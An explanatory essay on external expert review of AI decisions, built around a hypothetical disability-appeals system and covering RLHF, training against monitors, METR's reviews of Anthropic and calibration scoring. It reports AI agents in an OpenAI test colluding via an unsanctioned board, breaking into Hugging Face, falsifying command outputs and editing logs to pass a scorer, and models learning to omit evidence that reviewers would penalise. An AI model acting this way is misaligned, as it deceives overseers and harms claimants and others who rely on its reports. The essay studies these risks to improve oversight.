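# External expert review of AI judgements: the incentives it creates and the risk of concealment

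## What outside review of an AI system's judgements involves

External review of an AI system means having its judgements checked by experts who neither built the system nor answer to its builders. A judgement is the system's conclusion on a case, along with the confidence and reasons it states. External review is one form of human oversight, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes as every mechanism by which people monitor, check, intervene in or overrule an automated system. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Users do much of the daily checking, but they want an answer and have little time to question it. Outside experts can bring knowledge and independence that users lack, but someone has to decide what to show them.

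Suppose an agency gives its disability-benefit appeals to an AI system. For each appeal, the system reads the claimant's file (medical records, work history, letters and the original refusal) and writes a verdict of grant or deny, a confidence such as 85%, and a one-page summary of its reasons. An outside panel of doctors and lawyers reviews a sample. This scenario is plausible. In *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026), employees of the US Department of Veterans Affairs say that an automated tool meant to speed up claims review makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits.

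### The review loop

Suppose the system decides 10,000 appeals a month and the panel has time for 200. Review then runs in a loop of four steps.

1. Somebody selects the cases. A random draw gives a fair picture of the whole caseload. Sending the panel only the low-confidence cases turns up more doubtful decisions per hour of work, but then nobody ever looks at a wrong answer that came with 97% confidence.
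2. Evidence reaches the reviewer. The panel might get the full file, which can run to 600 pages, or only the summary. A doctor with twenty minutes per case will lean on the summary even when the file is there, and the system wrote the summary.
3. The reviewer gives a verdict. It may be a bare "uphold" or "overturn", a grade, or a written correction. A bare "uphold" is ambiguous, since it can mean that the reviewer checked the decision and found it right, or only that nothing looked wrong.
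4. The verdict changes something: the claimant's decision, the agency's rules for using the system, or the system itself.

Oversight information is whatever a reviewer would need to know to judge the output correctly. If some of it is lost at the second step, even a skilled reviewer will often be unable to recover it at the third.

### Too much to read, or too hard to judge

The panel has limited time, and it may also lack the knowledge to judge some cases. Researchers study both problems under the heading of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check unaided. Definitions differ in which problem they emphasize. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares two of them. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues wrote about making good use of limited human oversight during training,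 while in 2022 Bowman and colleagues wrote about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. *LLM Wardens* (2026) covers both the volume of output and the complexity of the tasks in one definition.

The benefits agency has the volume problem from its first day, with 9,800 appeals a month that no panel member reads. The difficulty problem could be harder to notice as it develops. Any doctor on the panel could master a single file in a day. But a system that has processed every appeal for years may base a denial on a pattern across thousands of files, and reading one file would not show the panel whether the pattern is sound. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), give the example of a person trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. They aim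 for feedback as good as that of a reviewer who understood all of the system's reasons and had unlimited time to consider them. In one method they describe, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's work, and a person judges.

As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reported no known documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such protocols in production. A panel today would probably have to rely on only the file, the summary and its own expertise.

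### How a verdict becomes a reward

A system can learn from the panel's verdicts only after somebody turns them into numbers. In reinforcement learning, the system produces outputs and each output earns a numerical reward. The training process tries to increase that reward by adjusting the system's internal parameters so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the reward on people's opinions of the outputs. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (2026) explains that RLHF uses these opinions because an exact formula for good work on a complex task is extremely hard to write, whereas people can often recognise good work.

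*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts what people will prefer. Finally, they have the language model produce many outputs, score each with the reward model, and train the language model towards higher scores.

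In the benefits case, panel members might see two summaries of the same appeal and pick the better one. The usual reward model, of a type called Bradley–Terry, gives each summary a score $r$ and treats the chance that a reviewer prefers summary A to summary B as

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two summaries have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A summary that leads by one point has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Developers fit the scores to the panel's choices, and the reward model can then score far more summaries than the panel could read. The formula has no term for whether the claimant qualifies, so her entitlement affects the scores only to the extent that it influenced the reviewers' choices.

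The value of outside review depends on the reviewers. RLHF makes a system safer if raters consistently reward harmless behaviour, but *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that this reasoning assumes raters recognise good performance and the reward model faithfully represents their preferences. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* warns that human feedback can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete. Developers seem to check whether raters agree less than one would expect. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which gave no figures on how often their raters agreed.

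For some tasks, developers can avoid the problem. Lambert describes a newer kind of training with verifiable rewards, in which a reliable check on the answer, such as a program that marks a sum or tests code, replaces human opinion. Disability appeals have no comparable check because the right answer depends on medical and legal judgement, so the experts' verdict is the closest substitute. There is already a market for this sort of expert opinion. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) covers start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models.

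### Incentives without intentions

In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), Agarwal, Lin and colleagues call an agent "incentivized" towards a behaviour only when the training signal locally raises the probability of that behaviour. Used this way, the term does not imply that the system wants anything, and they distinguish it from a model consciously reasoning about rewards.

A small calculation shows how an omission can qualify. Suppose some files contain a specialist's letter that cuts against the system's denial. The panel sees only summaries, and a summary with an awkward letter in it reads as less convincing, so the panel approves 65% of the denials whose summaries mention the letter and 80% of those whose summaries leave it out. Let an approval earn a reward of 1 and a rejection 0. If the system leaves the letter out with probability $p$, its average reward is

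$$0.80\,p + 0.65\,(1 - p) = 0.65 + 0.15\,p$$

Average approval rises with $p$, so training pushes $p$ up, even if the system has no wish to deceive anyone and no concept of the panel. If the panel instead has the full file, reviewers who find the missing letter may mark the summary down. If that lowers approval of the incomplete summaries to 50%, the average becomes $0.65 - 0.15\,p$, and the same training process pushes towards disclosure.

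The developers need no bad intent either. Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop in which tired overseers approve quickly and accept any rationale that reads fluently. If the developer counts those approvals as successes, training starts to favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which further weaken the next round of scrutiny. Their position paper presents the loop as a possibility, not something they measured, but it does follow from rewarding approval wherever approval and correctness differ. Agarwal and colleagues make a related assumption in their model, that RLHF can push an AI system towards a plausible wrong answer when it would do better to abstain. On the benefits panel, a firm denial would then score higher than an honest "the file does not settle this".

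### Measuring, correcting, training

An agency can use the same 200 verdicts in three ways. It can estimate the system's error rate. If the panel overturns 24 decisions in a random sample of 200, the estimate is 12%, give or take about 4.5 percentage points, and it covers only errors the panel could see. The agency can also correct individual decisions, so that 24 claimants get a new outcome while the 9,800 appeals outside the sample stay as they were. Or it can train the system on the verdicts, which changes how the system handles every later appeal.

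Training puts by far the most pressure on the system itself. Measuring the system or correcting a decision about one claimant leaves it unchanged, but training changes it in whatever way most easily raises the score. This is why Shah and colleagues advise caution about training on the output of a monitor, an automatic check for bad behaviour. The system may learn to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it.

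MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, uses a numerical example to compare selecting systems with a test and training them on it. In the example, only 10% of the available training methods yield an aligned system, meaning one that does what its developers intend, and the test passes 90% of aligned systems and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Among 100 systems, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. A developer who trains systems without the test and keeps the first that passes therefore has a 50% chance of an aligned system. If the developer instead penalises systems during training for failing the test, the chance is probably back near 10%. MacDermott compares two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence.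 Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, and the first passer-by gets the translation from ChatGPT.

The 10% figure depends on the strong assumption that every misaligned system that fails the test needs only a slight change to pass it while staying misaligned. MacDermott grants that this is a guess about how training behaves. The 50% figure has weaknesses too. If only 1% of methods work, and aligned systems are twice as likely to pass, screening raises the chance of getting an aligned system to only 2%. One commenter added that training methods may well succeed or fail together, in which case trying another would help little.

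The uses of expert review also overlap. An agency that measures five versions of the system and deploys the one the panel likes best is selecting somewhat for pleasing the panel, though much less than training would. A later team may also train on the panel's corrections if they are stored in a database.

Training on expert verdicts may still be reasonable. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), whose title refers to checks on a model's written chain of thought, argues that alignment training already relies on stand-ins for good behaviour, such as whether an output looks good to a judge, and that current models have mostly turned out well. The same post accepts that such training partly selects for misbehaviour the stand-in cannot catch, and that a stand-in is much more useful for evaluation if developers keep it out of training. This gives the benefits agency a reason to keep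 some reviewers' verdicts out of training entirely.

### Error, omission and deception

Suppose a claimant with a back injury has a specialist's letter saying that she cannot sit for more than twenty minutes, and the system wrongly denies her appeal. It may have made an honest error, misreading the letter's date and treating it as out of date. A careful reviewer can find this error if the summary cites the letter with the wrong date. Or the summary may omit the letter because summaries without awkward evidence scored better in training. Every sentence in that summary could still be true. In a case of deliberate deception, the system would have worked out that she qualifies and written a summary to get the denial past the panel.

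Concealment is the withholding or obscuring of oversight information. It includes both omission and deception, whatever the system intends. Shah and colleagues instead distinguish mainly between mistakes, where the system did not know that its output would cause harm, and misalignment, where it did. One of their examples of misalignment is a confident answer that withstands human scrutiny even though the system knows it is wrong. They use "know" very broadly, to include biases that a model has learned as a kind of instinct, so a trained habit of omission could count as misalignment even if the system did not plan it.

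Testing and other ordinary engineering practices should reduce honest errors, as should expert feedback if the experts can see the errors. But more feedback from a panel that sees only summaries would reinforce the system's habit of omitting information. Such a panel also cannot tell omission from deception, and it rewards both equally. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) observes that a review procedure can produce the right verdict and require each statement to be accurate without settling what other information reaches the overseer. If the system has information relevant to its output that the reviewers lack, the panel faces what researchers call the informed oversight problem.

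Current models already make milder omissions. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* repeats a list by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that includes models playing down problems in their own work and not pointing out obvious flaws unless asked. The list gives no rates, but the post accepts that these failures are systematic, even though it argues that today's models are mostly aligned.

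Feedback from the panel could teach the appeals system to read files more carefully, or to write whatever a doctor will sign after a twenty-minute review. For a while, the approval rate would look the same in either case. Under what conditions does expert feedback make a system more accurate rather than better at satisfying experts?

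## Who the outside experts are and what they are shown

Expert feedback favours accuracy only if the experts can see what makes a judgement wrong and are free to say so. Both depend on arrangements made before the review begins. For example, a benefits agency that uses an AI system might hire the panel itself, or a court might appoint it. The company that sold the agency the system might choose which files the panel reviews and keep the only record of what the system read.

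Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audit schemes in fields including finance, nursing homes and children's toys. They call oversight internal when the auditors work for the audited organisation or have a contract with it, and external when they do neither. By that definition, a consultant whom a company hires to audit its algorithm may not count as external, though many people would call this a third-party audit. *Outsider Oversight* recommends examining the arrangements themselves rather than relying on the labels.

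### What each arrangement can hide

In the benefits case, the main choices would work out roughly like this.

| Choice | If the agency or the vendor controls it | If somebody else controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays the panel | Reviewers who overturn too many decisions may lose the contract | Reviewers can be harsh at no cost to themselves, though they may know the system less well |
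| Who picks the cases | The kinds of file that the system handles badly may never reach the panel | A random draw, or one that follows complaints, can reach them |
| Who holds the records | The panel sees what it receives and cannot tell what is missing | The panel can compare a summary with the file behind it |
| Whether findings bind | A wrong denial can stand after the panel has rejected it | The claimant gets a new decision |
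| Whether findings come out | The agency can quote the flattering parts | Claimants and journalists can read the rest |

The choice of cases can distort a review even if nobody lies. Suppose 1,200 of the month's 10,000 decisions are wrong, and 900 of those come from the 2,000 files with missing medical records. The vendor suggests that the panel skip incomplete files, for the plausible reason that doctors cannot judge them fairly. The panel then samples from the other 8,000 files, which contain only 300 errors, and the error rate it measures falls from 12% to under 4%.

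Someone also chooses which questions the experts examine. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology was independent of facial recognition vendors and had access to their software, but it tested the software for years without measuring how it performed on different demographic groups. Raji and colleagues recount that this changed only after an outside audit called Gender Shades. The software turned out to misidentify Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

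Control over publication matters even when the auditors do good work. Raji and colleagues cite HireVue, a hiring software company that commissioned an audit from a consultancy and then managed how the findings reached the public.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Some of the most detailed outside reviews of 2026 assess a developer's claims about its models rather than a model's verdicts on single cases. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of the risk reports in which the AI company Anthropic argues that the dangers from its models are low. Unlike the benefits panel's feedback, METR's verdicts are addressed to the company and the public. But METR and the panel share a basic problem, which is that the organisation under review holds most of the evidence.

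Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low as of July. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, not an outside expert. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of what the models could do, not to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, the finding becomes less reassuring as the models improve.

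The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. It contained examples that the public version leaves out, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version could therefore still form too favourable a view of the monitoring. METR could tell readers that the missing examples made the monitoring look weaker, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of how much weaker.

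Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions while the company checked the text. Reviewers who know about a veto may still soften a draft before anyone asks them to, and the public might never learn that a vetoed review had existed.

METR had much deeper access for two reviews that it published on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. The companion review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.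 Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Under their agreement, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

The October review therefore had no redactions but fairly limited access, while the November assessment had extensive access and heavy redactions. Counting redactions would rank the two in the wrong order, because a company has less to remove from a review when the reviewers saw less.

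A reviewer can also agree with a conclusion while having serious doubts about the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. It found that the company's summary of a survey on model use had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because it also had other evidence, including its own tests of the model. If METR had answered only "uphold", Anthropic would have had reason to think that its argument had persuaded the reviewers.

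### Independence by invitation

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The aim is for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have equipment and workspace at Anthropic, and that the company cannot veto their findings. Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them.

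Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects Anthropic's comparison of the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

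The worry about friendships is reasonable, but METR has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which counts somewhat against it. The complaint about authority seems stronger to the extent that METR reviews Anthropic by agreement. Anthropic can carry on after being told its evidence is inadequate, and METR needs the company's consent to return. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of Anthropic's governance, also has the power to request an outside review and had not used it.

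OpenAI has gone less far. In November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the terms give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

### Who withholds, the developer or the system

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outsiders study how the agents had behaved. Two came from METR and one, Ryan Greenblatt, from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to the opening of their report as reposted by beSpacific (2026).

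In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports receiving about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' raw written reasoning, and talking with OpenAI staff. The investigation was unpaid. The transcripts showed that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

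Almost all of this data came from July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident. Yet OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned boards in training from May, and that they kept compromising its own systems after July 13. The agreement also ruled out questions about whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how good its own investigation was. The investigators also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had made inaccessible even to its own researchers.

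The agents interfered with the evidence as well. The investigators found that agents had falsified command outputs in more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of the set. All of the ones they found were easy-to-notice tests, so 7% is a minimum and gives little idea of how many subtler ones a reader might miss. Agents also tried to edit transcripts afterwards. They changed some logs, but the investigators did not see them alter the source of the transcripts in the week under study. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Mostly they were trying to get past an automatic scorer that they wrongly believed would fail them for obvious cheating.

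OpenAI limited what the investigators saw by choosing the dates, and the agents limited it by falsifying what was in the transcripts. A wider range of dates would have shown the investigators what happened in May, and a log that agents cannot alter would expose false outputs, but neither remedy would fix the other problem.

The benefits panel may not see the specialist's letter because the agency removed it from the file or because the system left it out of the summary. The panel cannot tell which happened from the summary alone. An agency that keeps full files from the panel, even just to save the doctors' time, also gives the system an incentive to leave such letters out.

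Reviewers can also miss information because of the tools they use. The investigators at OpenAI relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models to read the transcripts, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had accounted for roughly 5% of the activity under investigation. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description, and the AI analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had no specific evidence that the analyst had played the episode down on purpose, but anyone who read only its account would have been misled whether or not it had.

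Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar case at the company. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. The search found three, but it missed a set of relevant transcripts that contained a fourth. Nobody appears to have hidden the fourth incident, but staff found it only in August, while preparing records for METR, an outside organization. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

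### Review as a legal duty

All of these reviewers needed an invitation, but the European Union's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms a right to outside review. Under Article 21, a user who objects to a platform's decision to remove a post, for example, can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body must be financially independent of the platforms. If it finds for the user, the platform pays the body's fees. The platform must engage in good faith, but the body cannot impose a binding settlement.

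The platform also holds the evidence, which may include the only copy of the deleted post. If a platform does not supply the content, Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, decides for the user by default. The platform therefore gains no advantage within the procedure by staying silent, although it can still ignore the decision. Default decisions would make poor training data because they do not show whether the post broke the rules. A moderation system trained on them would learn mainly which disputes its operator had neglected.

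An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires annual independent audits of the large companies that build the most advanced AI models. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first US state law to require such audits. They start in 2028, so as of December 2026 nobody knows how thorough they will be.

A national scheme of licensed verifiers remains a proposal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites Hadfield and Clark (2026), who call on governments to license private organisations as regulators and to require AI developers to have one of them verify their compliance with the rules. Licensing could keep out incompetent reviewers. It would do less about the conflict of interest that Raji and colleagues describe in other industries, where the audited company selects and pays its auditor, unless the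 licensing authority also assigned auditors to companies. A federal law could also weaken existing state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubts that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have been better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

A requirement to undergo an audit does not settle how much the auditor may see, and existing standards differ on this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* compares two of them. AEF-1, a voluntary checklist from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets conditions for access to a developer's systems, data and documents, but does not require access to the underlying code, the development process or the staff. Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance in 2026. From the second level up, auditors would have deep access for months and could interview staff about how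 things work in practice. An auditor limited to documents would have to take the developer's account of its own procedures largely on trust.

### When review is only nominal

An independent doctor who sees the whole file can still approve a decision without checking it properly. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Green argues that the policies may even do harm, because they lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to whoever signs off. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it uses an algorithm, and to submit that justification to the public for approval.

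Much of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Expertise helped, but the accuracy of the most experienced radiologists still fell from about 82% to about 45%. They had the complete image in front of them, so missing records cannot explain the result.

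Time is the other constraint. At twenty minutes a case, the benefits panel spends about 67 hours a month on its 200 appeals. If every file ran to 600 pages and a doctor read a page a minute, reading them all would take 2,000 hours. An agency could truthfully say its reviewers have full access to every file while giving them about a thirtieth of the time they would need to read them.

Software developers may already be stretched in this way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* analysed leading open-source AI projects and found that code output rose while human review comments per line fell. Code from fleets of automated accounts drew far fewer comments per line still. This is the pattern one would expect if people were approving work they had not read, but a drop in comments is weak evidence by itself, since reviewers also comment less on code that needs less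 correction.

Green's argument is strongest against laws that put a person in the loop and assume that the person will cope. Designing the task around the reviewer can improve review. Vedadi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Physician-Centered Oversight of Conversational Diagnostic AI*, tested this in a randomised trial with simulated consultations. An AI system took each patient's history by text but was not allowed to give individual medical advice. It then sent a summary, a proposed diagnosis and a management plan to a primary care physician, who could revise them and remained responsible for the decision. Other physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same intake work under the same restrictions.

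Across 60 scenarios, the AI system's drafts led to better final decisions than the human drafts did. Supervising the AI also took the physicians less time than full consultations had taken in earlier work. The study probably understates what clinicians can do, as its authors acknowledge, because they were not working as they normally do. The results are encouraging for the benefits panel when drafts are honest and mostly good, but the study did not test whether physicians notice when a fluent draft leaves out a crucial symptom.

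Even with access and good tools, reviewers may not know enough. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, told a conference in October that reviewers need expertise suited to the particular system, EconoTimes reported. She added that testing a model without the software that turns it into an agent can miss much of what the agent does.

An organisation can also test directly whether the people who approve an AI system's work understand it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes an audit in which independent auditors pick a piece of AI research, such as a completed experiment or a change to a training recipe. The people responsible then have to explain it in a meeting without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. They must thoroughly understand its design, how it behaves and how they produced it, and know the results well. They don't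 have to explain a model's internal workings beyond what the field understands. If the people responsible fail, development of that piece would stop until they pass. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release its work.

This is a proposal, and the evidence for its deterrent effect comes partly from an older experiment. Mosier and colleagues found in 1996 that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. The proposed audits would examine a developer's own staff, but the benefits agency could audit its panel in the same way. An auditor would take a handful of denials that a doctor had upheld, put the summaries away, and ask the doctor why each claimant did not qualify. The auditor would have to read the full files first, because a doctor who had relied on a summary that omitted the specialist's letter might give a clear,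 confident and well-reasoned explanation of the wrong decision, and an auditor who had read only the same summary would accept it.

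## How experts' verdicts correct and calibrate the system

Suppose for now that the panel reads every file in full and always decides correctly. Its verdicts on a sample can then show how far the system's totals are off. In a batch of 1,000 appeals, the system approves 700 and denies 300. The panel checks a random sample of each, upholds 90% of the approvals and overturns 10% of the denials. The estimated number of valid claims is

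$$700 \times 0.90 + 300 \times 0.10 = 660$$

The system made about 100 wrong decisions, approving 70 invalid claims and denying 30 valid ones, although it approved only 40 claims too many overall.

The panel has to sample both approvals and denials. If it checked only approvals, it would learn nothing about the 300 denials, and the true total could be anywhere from 630 to 930. An agency worried about overpayment might well check only approvals, and its statistics would then leave out every wrongly denied claimant.

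The estimate also depends on which claims happen to be drawn. If the panel checks 100 approvals and 100 denials, another random draw might produce 86 upheld approvals and 13 overturned denials. The 95% margin of error is about 40 claims either way, which puts the total between roughly 620 and 700. With a large caseload, halving the margin takes about four times as many verdicts.

### Reusing the error rates

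The agency might want to reuse these results next month instead of paying for a new sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out how to do this for a related task, in which an AI model marks answers as correct or incorrect and people check some of the marks. They start from two rates. Sensitivity is the share of valid claims that the system approves, here 630 of 660, or 95%. Specificity is the share of invalid claims that it denies, here 270 of 340, or 79%. If the system approves a share $p$ of all claims, the estimated share of valid claims is

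$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

For the first batch this gives 66%, as it should. If the system approves only 600 of the next 1,000 appeals, the formula gives about 526 valid claims. Applying the old 90% and 10% to the new batch would give 580, which is too high, because when fewer valid claims come in, a larger share of the approvals is wrong.

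The formula works only if the system's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. It also becomes unstable when the denominator, which is 0.75 here, gets close to zero. Fiedler (2026) shows both problems in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, where AI judges marked biology answers from two models. For one judge, the denominator was 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. The agency should therefore measure the system's rates again after every update, and probably measure them separately for different types of claim, such as back injuries and psychiatric claims.

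### Calibration and the Brier score

Expert verdicts can also correct the system's stated confidence. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the claims it rates 80% likely to be valid are valid. If the panel finds that only 65% of them are, the agency can replace "80%" with "65%" wherever it appears, without changing the system itself. In practice, statisticians fit a smooth curve to such corrections, so they don't need many verdicts at every level of confidence.

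A system can be perfectly calibrated without being useful, for example by rating every claim in the first batch 66% likely to be valid. The Brier score measures calibration and usefulness together. It is the squared difference between the stated probability $q$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the claim is valid and 0 if it is not, so lower scores are better. The system that always answers 66% averages 0.224, while one that rates its 700 approvals at 90% and its 300 denials at 10% averages 0.09.

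The Brier score also makes honesty the best policy. If a claim has a chance $p$ of being valid, the expected loss from reporting $q$ is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The reported probability affects only the last term, which is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. For a claim with a 60% chance of being valid, the average penalty is 0.24 for reporting 60% and 0.33 for reporting 90%.

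Developers can build the Brier score into training, but using it alone can fail badly. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a small language model trained on the Brier score to answer questions. On questions of medium difficulty, its calibration error was only half a percentage point, but its accuracy was zero. A model can get a nearly perfect Brier score by giving wrong answers and reporting almost no confidence in them.

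*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) fixes this by adding a point for a correct answer:

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the answer is correct. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being correct, reporting that chance as its confidence gives the model an average reward of $p^2$, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its real confidence. With a reward of this form, the small model answered 63% of the medium questions correctly, and its calibration error was about four points.

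*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a logarithmic penalty is also proper but has no upper limit, which brings back the incentive to be wrong on purpose. If the model has a 10% chance of getting a question right, an honest attempt would score about −0.23 on average under this penalty, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0.

### A good score for predicting the panel

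So far we have assumed that the panel's verdict is correct. Suppose instead that the panel reads only the system's summary. The system approves a claim that has a 60% chance of being valid, but the summary is persuasive enough that the panel will uphold the approval 90% of the time. The best report now depends on whether the agency scores it against the panel's verdict or against the claim's actual validity.

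| System reports | Expected loss against the truth | Expected loss against the panel's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.09 |

The agency can calculate only the last column, where the inflated report gets the better score. The Brier score is still proper, but it now rewards accurate forecasts of the panel's verdicts. A calibration chart would show nothing wrong, because the panel upholds 90% of the claims that the system rates at 90%. Collecting more verdicts from the same panel would only make the system better at predicting them.

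Adding a point for each upheld decision, as in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, would extend the problem to the summary. The highest average reward would then be the square of the chance that the panel upholds the decision. The persuasive summary, with a 90% chance, would earn 0.81, while a fuller summary that reduced the chance to 60% would earn 0.36. A scoring rule designed to encourage honesty would therefore reward the system for leaving out information that makes the panel less likely to uphold its decision.

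Calibrating an AI judge against human opinions has the same weakness. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) warns that its method inherits the limitations of the human preference labels it uses and may not protect groups missing from the calibration data.

The agency could remedy this by calibrating only on cases that reviewers have studied in full, but it would have to pay for much more expert time or pool the results of many months. If reviewers uphold 60% of the approvals that the system rated at 90%, the agency can correct 90% to 60%. But in the time that the panel now spends on 200 appeals a month, it could read only six or seven files in full, which is far too few for calibration.

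### When experts disagree

Doctors who read the same full file can still reach different verdicts, and the usual figures can make them look more consistent than they are. Suppose two doctors each uphold 90% of decisions and agree with each other in 90% of cases. If they had upheld decisions at random at that rate, they would still have agreed 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they actually used:

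$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than chance.

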